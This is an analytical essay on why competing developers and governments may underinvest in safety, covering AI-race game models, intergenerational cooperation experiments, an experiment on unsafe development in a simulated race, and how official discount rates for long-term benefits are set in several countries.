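People who argue that any side would lose too much by slowing down often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this view, arguing that the gains from racing may be smaller than supporters think, and that when one side races, the other becomes more likely to race too. Based on a game model, RAND, an American research institute, suggests instead that incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

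A small example shows what the disagreement depends on. As before, winning is worth 100, and each side loses 400 in a catastrophe. Each side has an even chance of winning if both build, and gets 0 if neither does. The table shows one side's expected payoff.

| Chance of catastrophe | Both hold back | Builds alone | Both build | Holds back while rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 75 | 27.5 | −20 |
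| 15% | 0 | 25 | −17.5 | −60 |
| 30% | 0 | −50 | −85 | −120 |

At 5 percent, both sides prefer racing to holding back together, so they face no dilemma, whatever the public thinks of the risk. At 15 percent, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 30 percent, building alone is worse than holding back together, so each side will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they cooperate but can each catch a hare alone.

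The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the chance of catastrophe exceeds W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the loss from a catastrophe. In this example, the threshold is 20 percent. A company that counts only its own profits might consider the loss no larger than the prize, which would raise the threshold to at least 50 percent. A government that counts its citizens' lives would have a much lower threshold. Which game the players are in therefore depends partly on whether they count harm to others.

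Even in a stag hunt, a side that expects its rival to build does better by building too. In the last two columns of the table, the 400 loss is equally likely whether this side builds or not, so it doesn't affect the choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument about the timing of deployment and concludes that the size of a shared catastrophe does not deter a race. In the example, though, the loss is irrelevant only if the rival is going to build anyway.

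### When rivals can respond to each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a constant speed g, slower than the companies' top speed of 1. Both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, but only while the more advanced company is beyond what safety knowledge can handle.

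Suppose a company's profits grow at a rate α as its own technology advances and shrink at a rate β as its rival's technology advances. Let λ be the constant rate at which racing causes disaster. The possible outcomes then fall into three ranges.

| Danger of racing | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| λ between the two limits | Racing, or keeping pace with safety |
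| λ above (1 − g)α | Keeping pace with safety only |

In one of their examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. The danger is 0.9, which is in the middle range. If both companies keep pace with safety, each can expect 0.40 for every unit of its current profit rate, compared with 0.345 if both race. But a company with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing can expect only 0.340. The race can therefore continue even though both would gain by ending it.

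Above the higher limit, a permanent race breaks down even if the companies make no agreement. The danger depends only on the more advanced company, so the leader can make both companies safe for a while by slowing down, and this is worth more to it than the advantage it loses. The risk of a catastrophe now counts in the comparison, because the leader's own choice changes that risk. If technology is already far ahead of safety, however, waiting would take too long to be worthwhile, and the leader keeps racing.

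Below the lower limit, the companies race because they earn more that way, even after counting the danger to themselves. Trusting each other would not make them want to stop, but Fudenberg and Koh note that having to bear more of the harm to other people could.

In some versions of the model, greater patience can also lead companies to choose restraint. If the danger grows as technology gets further ahead of safety, the worst of it comes late in the race, so companies that care more about the future have more reason to keep technology in step with safety. If the danger is the same at any distance beyond the safe level, the discount rate does not affect either limit.

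Information about rivals generally reduces the danger here, although it increased the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Teams in that model choose only once, so they can use what they know only to judge how much safety to give up. Companies that can respond to each other can show restraint when their rivals do. Secrecy weakens this effect, because a company that develops an AI model in private can build a lead before its rival finds out. In the middle range of danger, keeping pace may then be possible only if the period of secrecy is short.

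Seeing what a rival does may still not be enough to avoid disaster without trust. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that suspect their rival might be the kind that never stops racing. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the companies may stop at once or race until disaster strikes. Better monitoring can make things worse at that level of trust, because a company that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for proof before stopping itself.

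In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Their answers fit a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma, though they didn't commit either man to pausing.

### How much is a head start worth?

These models show that, in principle, patient rivals can neglect safety when they gain from arriving first, when others share the harm, or when they cannot trust each other to slow down. The models cannot show how strong each of these factors is in the real AI industry.

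In Gan's model, a company with a year's lead over two rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three are level. Gan chose that advantage to reproduce the assumed speed, rather than estimating it from how markets reward early arrival. If a head start counted for half as much, the companies would spend 8 percent of their computing power on research instead of 50 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49 percent instead of 75 percent. If it counted for twice as much, they would take all the computing power that now serves customers for research, and the probability would rise to 81 percent.

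## Laboratory experiments on later generations and on races

Race models predict what players would do if they cared only about their own payoffs. Laboratory researchers can pay people under similar rules and see how many behave that way. None of the main experiments offers a player a larger reward for waiting longer, so impatience cannot explain their results.

### A pool that later players inherit

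Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the future*, introduced the Intergenerational Goods Game to study how people treat those who come after them. Five players form a "generation" and share a pool of 100 units, which are worth money. Each player can take up to 20. If the five take 50 units or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next generation. If they take more, all later generations get nothing. After each generation there is an 80 percent chance that another follows, so a game lasts five generations on average.

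All the players together earn 250 on average if every generation takes 50 units, but only 100 if the first generation takes everything. Restraint halves the first generation's earnings, though, and only other people benefit. A selfish player would take 20 units, however patient. The game therefore combines external harm with a short decision horizon.

Among the American online workers who took part, 68 percent took 10 units or fewer, an equal share of the safe total. Hauser and colleagues call these players cooperators and the others defectors. Yet of the 18 games that went on to a second generation, only 4 still had a full pool in that generation, 2 had a full pool in the third, and none did in the fourth.

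A few defectors were enough to exhaust the pool. If four players take 10 units and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool is gone. If 68 percent of people are cooperators, a random group of five will be all cooperators only about 15 percent of the time (0.68⁵ ≈ 0.15). The actual survival rate was slightly higher, at 22 percent, which is possible because a player who takes less than 10 can make up for one who takes a little more.

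In another 20 games, each player proposed an amount and everyone had to take the median proposal, the third largest of the five. All 20 pools lasted until their games ended. The table shows why, using cooperators who want 10 units and defectors who want 20.

| Players | Rule | What the five take | Total | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cooperators, two defectors | No vote | 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 | 70 | Lost |
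| Three cooperators, two defectors | Vote binds everyone | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 50 | Refills |
| Three cooperators, two defectors | Vote binds only the cooperators | 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 | 70 | Lost |
| Two cooperators, three defectors | Vote binds everyone | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 100 | Lost |

The vote gives control to the majority, so it helps only if most people already care about their successors. When a project benefits the voters themselves, by contrast, even selfish people may choose to cooperate as long as everyone else has to.

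Voting also raised the share of cooperators from 68 to 88 percent, probably because some people will give up half their money only if others do the same. Even without this increase, the change in the counting rule would have helped a great deal. When 68 percent of people are cooperators, at least three out of five will be cooperators about 81 percent of the time, and this rises to nearly 99 percent of the time when 88 percent are.

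Hauser and colleagues then made restraint less attractive. When they lowered the safe total, the chance that a voting group kept its pool fell by about 15 percentage points for every 10 units. When they lowered the chance of another generation, the chance that the group kept its pool fell by only about 5 points for every 10 points. Players reacted more to having to give up more than to a lower chance that anyone would benefit, though voting groups still did much better than groups without a vote.

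When the vote bound only three of the five players, most of the benefit disappeared. Hauser and colleagues recombined the players' real choices at random to simulate longer games. After 15 generations, 84 percent of pools survived if the vote bound everyone, but only 1.5 percent if it bound three players. They compare the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that set binding emission limits for only some countries. Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim report in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (2025) that voluntary agreements did no better in a different climate game.

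These results support a rule that covers every competitor, but they exaggerate how useless a partial rule is, because the sharp threshold lets one greedy player destroy the whole pool. If harm instead grew steadily with the amount taken, restraint by three players would still prevent some of it.

### Voting when nobody knows the limit

Players in the original game knew exactly how much they could safely take. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) set the limit at 40 units and told half the groups only that it was between 30 and 50.

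Without a vote, groups that inherited a full pool renewed it in 2 of 12 cases when they knew the limit and in 3 of 13 when they did not. With a vote, they renewed it in 28 of 32 and 22 of 26 cases, respectively, so voting clearly helped under both conditions. There are too few cases to rule out harm from uncertainty about the limit, and in simulations that reshuffled the players, this uncertainty lowered the renewal rate under voting from 90 to 78 percent.

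The simulations also separate the effect of the counting rule from the effect of people changing their minds.

| Share of simulated groups that renew the pool | Known limit | Uncertain limit |
|---|---|---|
| No vote | 19% | 8% |
| Same choices, but the median applies to everyone | 33% | 56% |
| Real votes | 90% | 78% |

When players knew the limit, most of the improvement came from lower proposals. When they didn't know it, most of the improvement came from the counting rule, because their choices were more spread out and extreme choices have little effect on the median.

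A range of 30 to 50 is still mild uncertainty, because a group can be certain of saving the pool by taking 30. Someone working on a new technology may not know whether a dangerous threshold exists, or may find out only after crossing it.

Hauser and colleagues looked for a similar effect of democracy outside the laboratory. Across 128 countries, those with higher scores on *The Economist*'s democracy index tended to have more sustainable energy policies, and the score accounted for 36 percent of the variation. The relationship remained after they controlled for income, inequality, literacy, corruption and several other differences between countries. This is still weak evidence about voting, because countries differ in ways these controls don't cover, and citizens of a democracy usually elect representatives instead of setting a limit by median vote. Balmford and colleagues note that cooperation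 can fall when representatives decide, and that democracies are common while progress on climate change has been poor.

### Deciding alone and deciding together

A pool can run out because people do not care about their successors, or because they do not expect others in their own generation to limit what they take. Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026), in *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, separated these explanations by varying the number of people who decide.

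Their pool holds 60 units and refills if a generation takes no more than 30. In one version, a single person decides for the whole generation and can take up to 60. In the other, three people choose at the same time, without talking, and each can take up to 20. The researchers paid three times as much per unit in the three-person version, so in both versions a player who took half the maximum instead of all of it gave up €4.50.

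Among people who decided alone, 98 percent of those in the first generation and 96 percent of those in a later one preserved the pool. With three deciders, only 70 percent of individuals in the first generation and 76 percent in a later one kept to their safe share of 10 units.

Those individual rates are too low to protect the pool for long. If each of three people holds back with a probability of 0.70, the chance that all three do so is

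0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70 ≈ 0.34

Bayle and colleagues put the group rate at about 0.40, because their calculation uses a slightly higher individual rate of 73.5 percent. Their game has five generations, and the expected number that have a full pool is

E = 1 + p₁ × (1 + p + p² + p³)

where p₁ is the chance that the first generation preserves the pool and p is the chance that each later one does. With p₁ at about 0.40 and p at about 0.50, the pool lasts for about 1.7 generations, compared with 4.7 when people decide alone. The individual rates of 70 and 76 percent would give 1.6.

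This calculation underestimates survival because it does not account for the units some players left by taking less than their safe share. Two people who each take 5 units, for example, leave room for a third who takes 20. Simulations using the actual amounts give an expected survival of 2.2 generations with three deciders, still less than half the figure for people deciding alone.

The need for three people to agree explains little of the gap. If players in groups had behaved as they did alone, all three would have held back about 94 percent of the time. People became less careful when they shared the decision. They were not competing for a prize, and nobody's pay depended on what the other two took. Perhaps some thought their sacrifice would be wasted, while others counted on their partners to save the pool. Bayle and colleagues did not ask players what they expected of each other, so we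 cannot separate these motives using their data. Balmford and colleagues did ask, and found that people who expected others to take less also took less, though this does not show that the expectation caused the choice.

Decisions in the final generation cast some doubt on how much players held back for the sake of the future. Nobody would use the pool afterwards, yet 65 percent of lone deciders and 63 percent of people in groups took no more than half of their maximum. They may have misunderstood the game, disliked taking everything or cared little about the money. Compared with those figures, having successors increased the share who held back by only about 30 percentage points among lone deciders and roughly 10 in groups. Concern for the future is therefore weaker than the 97 percent figure suggests, and it seems to have less influence when other people share the decision.

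The participants were visitors to science events in Montpellier, and 100 of the 260 were under 18. Some were reluctant to accept any payment. Half of the people in the three-person version came from a single session in which nobody decided alone, so assignment to versions was not fully random. The main difference remains among people who made no mistakes on the comprehension questions. Of those deciding alone, 99 percent preserved the pool, while 75 to 86 percent of those in groups kept to their share.

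This gap comes from observed behaviour, unlike the shares in Gan's decomposition. It suggests that shared responsibility can lead to neglect even without a race. An agency solely responsible for a flood barrier knows that its decision will determine the outcome, whereas one of several AI developers may doubt that its own caution will make any difference.

### Giving people a say or a stake in what happens later

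Changing decision-makers creates a further problem, because people cannot be sure what their successors will do. Sherstyuk, Tarui and colleagues (2015), in *Intergenerational Games with Dynamic Externalities and Climate Change Experiments*, compared games in which the same players stayed in charge with games in which new players took over. Looking after a shared resource was harder when the players changed. Earlier players had little incentive to care about those who followed, and uncertainty about later players' choices caused problems even when everyone's incentives matched.

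One possible answer is to let a generation commit its successors. In *Binding the future boosts intergenerational sustainability*, Halali and Perez (2025) let players bind later generations to continue cooperating. Many players wanted this option even though it was costly, and it led more chains of generations to preserve the common pool. Later generations tended to keep using the option.

Players' willingness to pay to bind the next generation suggests that they also care about the generations after it. If today's players leave a full pool, the next generation benefits whether or not it is bound, so binding it helps only the people who come later. Halali and Perez call this concern for more distant successors "long-sighted altruism".

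Perez argued in *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms* (2022) that AI safety, climate change and the risk of asteroid impacts all need sustained effort from successive governments. The experimenter enforces commitments in a laboratory, but a legislature can usually repeal what an earlier one passed. This is one reason the Americans in Jacobs and Matthews's survey doubted promises about the distant future. But making repeal harder would also make it harder to correct mistakes, which early safety rules for a new technology are likely to contain.

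Another approach is to give decision-makers a personal stake in later results. In an experiment reported in *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021), some players had a 50 percent chance of inheriting the resource themselves. These players cooperated more, as expected if short decision horizons cause neglect. The arrangement is a small-scale version of paying executives in shares that they must keep after leaving the job.

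However, the benefit disappeared when players also heard recordings of people chatting. Chang and colleagues suspect that the noise made the group seem larger, which led players to think they were less likely to benefit from the pool later. If background noise can cancel the benefit, the result may not be reliable enough to predict how executives would respond to a change in their pay.

*When money is not enough* (2026) describes two experiments with more than 2,200 participants in total. People were more likely to manage a resource sustainably when they knew that their choices affected a later generation. Moderate payments alone did not have this effect, but awareness and payments together worked best. This supports telling decision-makers plainly who will bear the harm, though a company's directors may already know and go ahead anyway, as DuPont's did.

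### An AI race in the laboratory

None of these games offers a prize for getting ahead, but the one in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) does. The researchers paired people online, and each person played a company in a race to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half.

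The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last, which gives an average of nine rounds. Whoever has taken more steps by the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. In each round, players also earn 1 point each if both play safe and 2 each if both play unsafe. If they choose differently, the unsafe player gets 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.

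Unsafe choices also create a risk of a setback, in which a player loses everything they earned in the race. Only a winner, or both players in a tie, can suffer one. The probability is

maximum risk × share of the player's choices that were unsafe

If the maximum risk is 60 percent, someone who wins after playing unsafe in half the rounds has a 30 percent chance of a setback.

#### The registered predictions

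Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, publishing them before they collected the data. This prevents researchers from presenting a chance pattern as something they had predicted. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected players' general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict how often they chose unsafe development.

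Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict what they did in the race.

The researchers later added a version with a maximum risk of 10 percent, in which players chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time. The difference from the riskier versions is statistically significant in a direct comparison, but not after controlling for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. In the 10 percent version, 69 percent of the players came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version. The added version is therefore weak evidence that people take more risks when the danger is low.

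The rules may help explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. The table shows a player's expected points in a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe.

| What the player does | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Plays unsafe once | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always plays unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

A single unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize, and it adds little danger even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. Always choosing the unsafe option is a bad strategy at the higher risk levels, but being slightly less safe than a careful rival is worthwhile at every level. Many real contests may work the same way if a company can win by cutting its testing by a few weeks.

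#### The patterns found afterwards

After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other explanations in the data. Such exploratory analysis is a good source of hypotheses, but confirming them requires a further experiment, because some patterns appear by chance in any large dataset. The researchers' main regressions cover 338 participants.

The clearest pattern was that players tended to follow their rivals. In one of the simpler models, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. The relationship was weaker in the preregistered type of model, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that model, a rival's unsafe choice raised the odds by about a third for a player who had just played safe, which was not quite statistically significant by the usual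 standard (p = 0.057).

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development. That result was barely significant in a model that included the player's first choice (p = 0.048) and not significant without it (p = 0.113). For players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimated effect of being behind was slightly in the opposite direction.

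A player who is losing might take more risks in this game because unsafe development earns more points in every round and because a player who loses the race cannot suffer a setback. Real companies do not have that protection, since a developer in third place can still cause an accident and would face the consequences.

Players who chose unsafe development in the first round were somewhat more likely to choose it later. If people copy their rivals as well, one early unsafe choice could lead to many more on both sides. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend more transparency, monitoring and believable commitments to safety, which might interrupt this process, but they did not test these measures.

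Every participant raced a rival for the same prize, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe development was due to competition. Comparing them with people working alone towards a fixed target would help to show this, much as Bayle and colleagues compared lone deciders with groups. The setback also harmed only the player who took the risk. A version in which one player's accident wipes out both players' earnings would be closer to the catastrophes in most race models.

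### From small games to large organisations

Players in these experiments had little to lose. Hauser and colleagues paid a bonus of at most $1, and Bayle and colleagues paid €2.58 on average. Hauser and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people were about as generous online as in laboratories with stakes roughly ten times higher. This suggests that the difference between $1 and $10 matters little, but it is weak evidence about executives who might lose billions. The difference in cooperation between two versions of a game is more likely to hold outside the experiments than the percentage of people who cooperated in either version.

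The "generations" were also close together in time. Bayle and colleagues assigned players to generations only after everyone had chosen, so no time separated them. *Neural mechanisms underlying interindividual differences in intergenerational sustainable behavior* describes a version in which the next group plays about seven days later. Even then, the successors are adults much like the players, and the worst that can happen to them is missing a small payment. A one-week gap cannot reproduce decades in which governments change, staff retire and people forget why a precaution was necessary.

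In these games, a group that stays below the limit is certain to leave a full pool, whereas safety research may find nothing useful. Similar uncertainty in the games would probably make some of the generous players less willing to give up their money.

Finally, the players were individuals spending their own winnings. A chief executive who would leave half of a pool to strangers may have investors who can replace anyone who slows the company down. But organisations can also negotiate, sign contracts and inspect each other's work, which most of these players could not do. It is therefore hard to say whether companies and governments would do better or worse than the players.

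## Discount rates in government decisions

Many governments publish the discount rate that officials must use when they appraise a flood barrier, a vaccine stockpile or a safety regulation. A published rate shows how much of the discount on future benefits comes from impatience and how much from other causes. Whether the rate is what stops preventive projects depends on what happens to them before and after appraisal.

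### The Ramsey rule

Most official rates that aim to reflect people's well-being start from a rule that Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, worked out in 1928. Suppose a country can give up one unit of consumption this year and get 1 + r units next year. Consumption per person is c₀ this year and c₁ next year, and u′(c) is the well-being that one more unit would add. Let ρ be the government's yearly rate of pure time preference. The sacrifice is just worthwhile when

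u′(c₀) = (1 + r) × u′(c₁) / (1 + ρ)

An extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Economists usually assume that u′(c) = c^(−η), where η measures how quickly extra income loses value. If η is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, and if η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. When consumption grows at a rate g, the condition becomes

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^η

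and for small rates this is close to

r = ρ + ηg

With ρ at 0.5 percent, η at 1 and growth at 2 percent, the discount rate is 2.5 percent. Impatience accounts for only a fifth of it. The rest comes from growth, which would make people about seven times as rich after a century. If consumption shrank by 1 percent a year instead, the formula would give a rate of −0.5 percent, and a benefit to people in that poorer future would count for more than the same benefit today.

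The British government used these numbers until 2026 and added 1 percent for catastrophes, which made the rate 3.5 percent. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) describes the extra 1 percent as an allowance for unpredictable events such as natural disasters, plus a small premium because public projects tend to pay off when incomes are high. If the 1 percent were a yearly chance of losing everything, the chance of getting through a century would be only 37 percent. This allowance also brings Growiec and Prettner's paradox of doom into official appraisals, since a greater danger raises the discount rate.

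### The case for using market returns

The rival approach bases the discount rate on what the money would have earned elsewhere. If the government takes 100 from investors who would have made 7 percent and spends it on a project that returns 3 percent, the country has 103 a year later instead of 107. Economists call the forgone return the social opportunity cost. HM Treasury used this approach to set its rate until 2003, and the 7 percent rate in American guidance is an estimate of the average return on private capital before tax.

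But "the market return" could mean 7 percent or 2 percent. Private investors earn 7 percent partly as a reward for taking risks. In its January 2025 guidance, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2025) put the yield on American government bonds after inflation at 1.5 percent for three years, rising to 2.3 percent for thirty. CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, also argues that market rates are biased when climate change and damage to nature have made market failures widespread. Relying on invested money to pay for a later loss is also difficult in practice, because a government that decides against a flood barrier rarely puts the money aside, and its successors could spend it if it did.

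The two approaches now give similar answers for safe benefits. The Treasury commissioned the economists Mark Freeman and Ben Groom to review the British rate, and Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, updated each part of the formula. They kept pure time preference at 0.5 percent, cut expected growth to 1.5 percent, raised η to 1.25 and subtracted 0.5 points because the possibility of a severe slump gives a country reason to save:

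0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.875 percent

British inflation-linked bonds were yielding between 1.7 and 2.2 percent in June 2026, and the review settled on 2 percent.

The addition for risk remains in dispute. Roads and railways are most useful when the economy is doing well, which makes them less valuable than a project that pays the same amount in good times and bad. Freeman and Groom could justify adding 0.5 percentage points based on models of well-being, or 1.9 based on market data. They chose 1, which gives a standard rate of 3 percent.

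Protection against disasters is different because, like insurance, it is most valuable when people are worst off. For programmes such as pandemic preparedness, Freeman and Groom recommended subtracting 0.5 percentage points instead of adding 1, which gives a rate of 1.5 percent. This matters for slow-payoff safety work because, on their reasoning, the standard rate is too high for any project whose main benefit is to avert an economy-wide disaster, even if nobody involved is impatient.

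### Is it fair to discount later people's well-being?

The ethical dispute is about ρ. Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible" to count later well-being for less. In a 2006 review of climate change for the British government, Nicholas Stern set ρ at only 0.1 percent, to account for the chance that humanity would not survive to benefit. With η at 1 and growth at 1.3 percent, his discount rate was 1.4 percent. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, chose values that matched market returns. In his 2007 model, ρ was 1.5 percent, η was 2 and growth was about 2 percent, for a discount rate near 5.5 percent.

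A benefit of 1 billion in 100 years has a present value of 249 million at Stern's discount rate and less than 5 million at Nordhaus's. Most of the gap between the rates comes from different assumptions about how rich people will become and how little an extra dollar will then be worth to them. Pure time preference accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points, although the disagreement is often described as one about the moral standing of future people.

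The main argument against setting ρ at zero is that it may require too much sacrifice from people alive today. Without discounting, a project that yields one pound a year for ever is worth any finite sacrifice now. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that people may reasonably give their own generation some priority. Others add that a democratic government should respect its citizens' impatience. I think this second argument is weaker for harms that fall on people who cannot yet vote, because citizens' patience with their own money is a poor guide to what they may impose on others.

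As a compromise, Britain required officials to appraise projects lasting over 50 years a second time, omitting pure time preference (the part of the discount rate that reflects impatience). This raised the present value of a billion in 100 years from 51 million to 77 million, so pure time preference had removed about a third of the value left after the other adjustments. Freeman and Groom recommended replacing the second calculation with a list of undiscounted benefits by date, so that ministers could discuss fairness between generations separately.

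### Why the rate might fall with time

Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, argued in 1998 that uncertainty about the right discount rate is a reason to use a low one for distant benefits. Suppose the rate is either 1 percent or 7 percent for the whole period, with equal chances. A benefit of $1 billion in 100 years is then worth $370 million today at the low rate and about $1 million at the high rate. The decision-maker needs the average of these two present values, $185 million, which is equivalent to using a single rate of 1.7 percent. Using the average rate of 4 percent would give a present value of only $20 million.

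| Years until the benefit | Effective rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 3.5% |
| 50 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 1.7% |
| 200 | 1.4% |

After a century, the 7 percent case contributes almost nothing to the average, so the result depends almost entirely on the 1 percent case.

Christian Gollier, a French economist, pointed out that the result reverses if an investor instead averages what one pound would grow to in 100 years at each rate. The effective rate is then 6.3 percent and rises with time. He and Weitzman settled the puzzle in 2010 by showing that both methods give the same rate, which falls with time, once the calculation allows for how much an extra pound is worth in each case.

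The argument also requires the uncertainty to last. If the rate were drawn afresh every year, the effective rate would stay at 3.9 percent no matter how far off the benefit was. Freeman and Groom checked this against British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary fluctuations were too small and brief to justify much decline in the rate. Only the possibility of a long period of slow growth justified a substantial decline, of 0.75 percentage points over 100 years, compared with a full point in the existing British schedule.

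### Official rates in three countries

American agencies follow two sets of instructions, Circular A-4 for regulations and Circular A-94 for spending programmes. Under the 2003 version of A-4, agencies were to show results at discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent, and could add a calculation at a lower rate when a rule would affect later generations. A revision in November 2023 replaced both rates with 2 percent. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the revision also set rates for the distant future that fell gradually to 1.1 percent and provided for an update every three years.

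President Trump ordered the revision withdrawn in January 2025, and OMB reinstated the 2003 text the following month. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) then restored the 1992 instructions for spending programmes, which use a 7 percent rate. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* describes how the Environmental Protection Agency passed the older rates on to its staff. OMB (2026) published new rates in March 2026, but only for narrower tasks such as deciding whether to lease or buy a building.

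Britain has moved the other way. Its *Green Book*, the manual departments must follow when proposing significant spending, introduced declining rates in 2003. Until October 2026 the rate was 3.5 percent for the first 30 years, 3 percent for years 31 to 75 and 2.5 percent for years 76 to 125. Each rate applies only to its own years, so officials discounted a benefit in year 50 at 3.5 percent for 30 years and 3 percent for the other 20. The headline rate is now 3 percent. The government announced the cut in September 2026 as part of a plan to raise investment, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. They will review the rate every five years.

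New Zealand's Treasury uses both approaches. Since October 2024 it has told agencies to appraise non-commercial proposals at 2 percent for the first 30 years and 1.5 percent for the next 70, then to repeat the calculation at 8 percent, a rate based on market returns.

The table shows the present value, in millions, of a benefit of 1 billion under each schedule.

| Schedule | In 10 years | In 50 years | In 100 years |
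|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 7% | 508 | 34 | 1.2 |
| United States, 3% | 744 | 228 | 52 |
| United States, 2% (2023 revision, held constant) | 820 | 372 | 138 |
| Britain, 3.5% falling to 2.5% (until October 2026) | 709 | 197 | 51 |
| British review, standard projects, 3% falling to 2.25% | 744 | 251 | 78 |
| British review, protection against disasters, 1.5% falling to 0.75% | 862 | 524 | 339 |
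| New Zealand, 2% falling to 1.5% | 820 | 410 | 195 |

The highest figure is less than twice the lowest for a benefit ten years away, but nearly 300 times the lowest for one 100 years away. The choice of rate therefore matters much more for nuclear waste or sea walls than for safety work that might pay off within a decade.

### What experts and home buyers accept

In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed over 200 experts on discounting. The median recommended rate for safe long-term benefits was 2 percent, which more than three-quarters of the experts found acceptable. Recommendations still varied widely, and an earlier version of the study reported answers from 0 to 10 percent, with a mean of 2.27 percent.

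Most of the experts did not follow the simple Ramsey rule. Their average answers were 1.1 percent for pure time preference (though the most common answer was zero), 1.35 for η and 1.7 percent for growth. Under the rule, these give a rate of about 3.4 percent, over a point higher than the average they recommended. Many evidently wanted to allow for things the rule leaves out, such as uncertainty about growth. This survey and the British review both arrived at 2 percent, but the agreement is weaker confirmation because Freeman and Groom worked on both, and because the survey covered economists who study discounting rather than the public. The bond yields are more independent evidence.

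House prices show what people do with their own money. Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel used them in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (2015), which covers Britain and Singapore. In both countries, some buyers get a freehold, which lasts for ever, and others get a leasehold, which returns the home to the landowner after a fixed period. The difference in price is what buyers will pay today for all the rent after the lease runs out. If buyers discount at r and rents grow at g, a lease of T years should sell below the freehold price by a fraction

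e^(−(r − g)T)

Giglio and colleagues found that a 100-year lease on a property was more than 10 percent cheaper than permanent ownership, and concluded that buyers discount rents a century away at less than 2.6 percent. If the discount rate were 6 percentage points above the growth rate of rents, the lease would be only a quarter of a percent cheaper.

Freeholds might sell for more because they are better homes or easier to manage, so the study also compared the shorter leases with leases of many hundreds of years, which have the same legal form but are worth nearly as much as a freehold. In 2018, Philippe Bracke, Edward Pinchbeck and James Wyatt pointed out that British owners of leasehold flats now have a right to buy an extension, which affects the price of a short lease. They studied London sales from 1987 to 1991, before most owners had this right, and again found that discount rates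 were low over the long term and fell as the time horizon lengthened.

Rents are also risky, so buyers want a higher return. Giglio, Maggiori, Stroebel and other colleagues later argued that protection against climate disasters should be discounted at a lower rate than housing because its benefits come in bad times.

A buyer who plans to move in ten years will still pay for rent in the distant future, because the next buyer will pay for it too. The house prices therefore do not prove that people care about the twenty-second century. Nobody can resell their share of the benefit from preventing a pandemic, so people may pay for a long lease but neglect a pandemic stockpile, even if they are equally patient in both cases.

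### How often does the rate decide?

The discount rate determines the outcome of some decisions. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide at $120 with a discount rate of 2.5 percent and $340 with a rate of 1.5 percent. A rule that costs $200 for each tonne avoided would fail a cost-benefit test at 2.5 percent and pass at 1.5 percent. Lowering the discount rate from 7 to 2 percent multiplies the present value of a benefit 30 years away by more than four.

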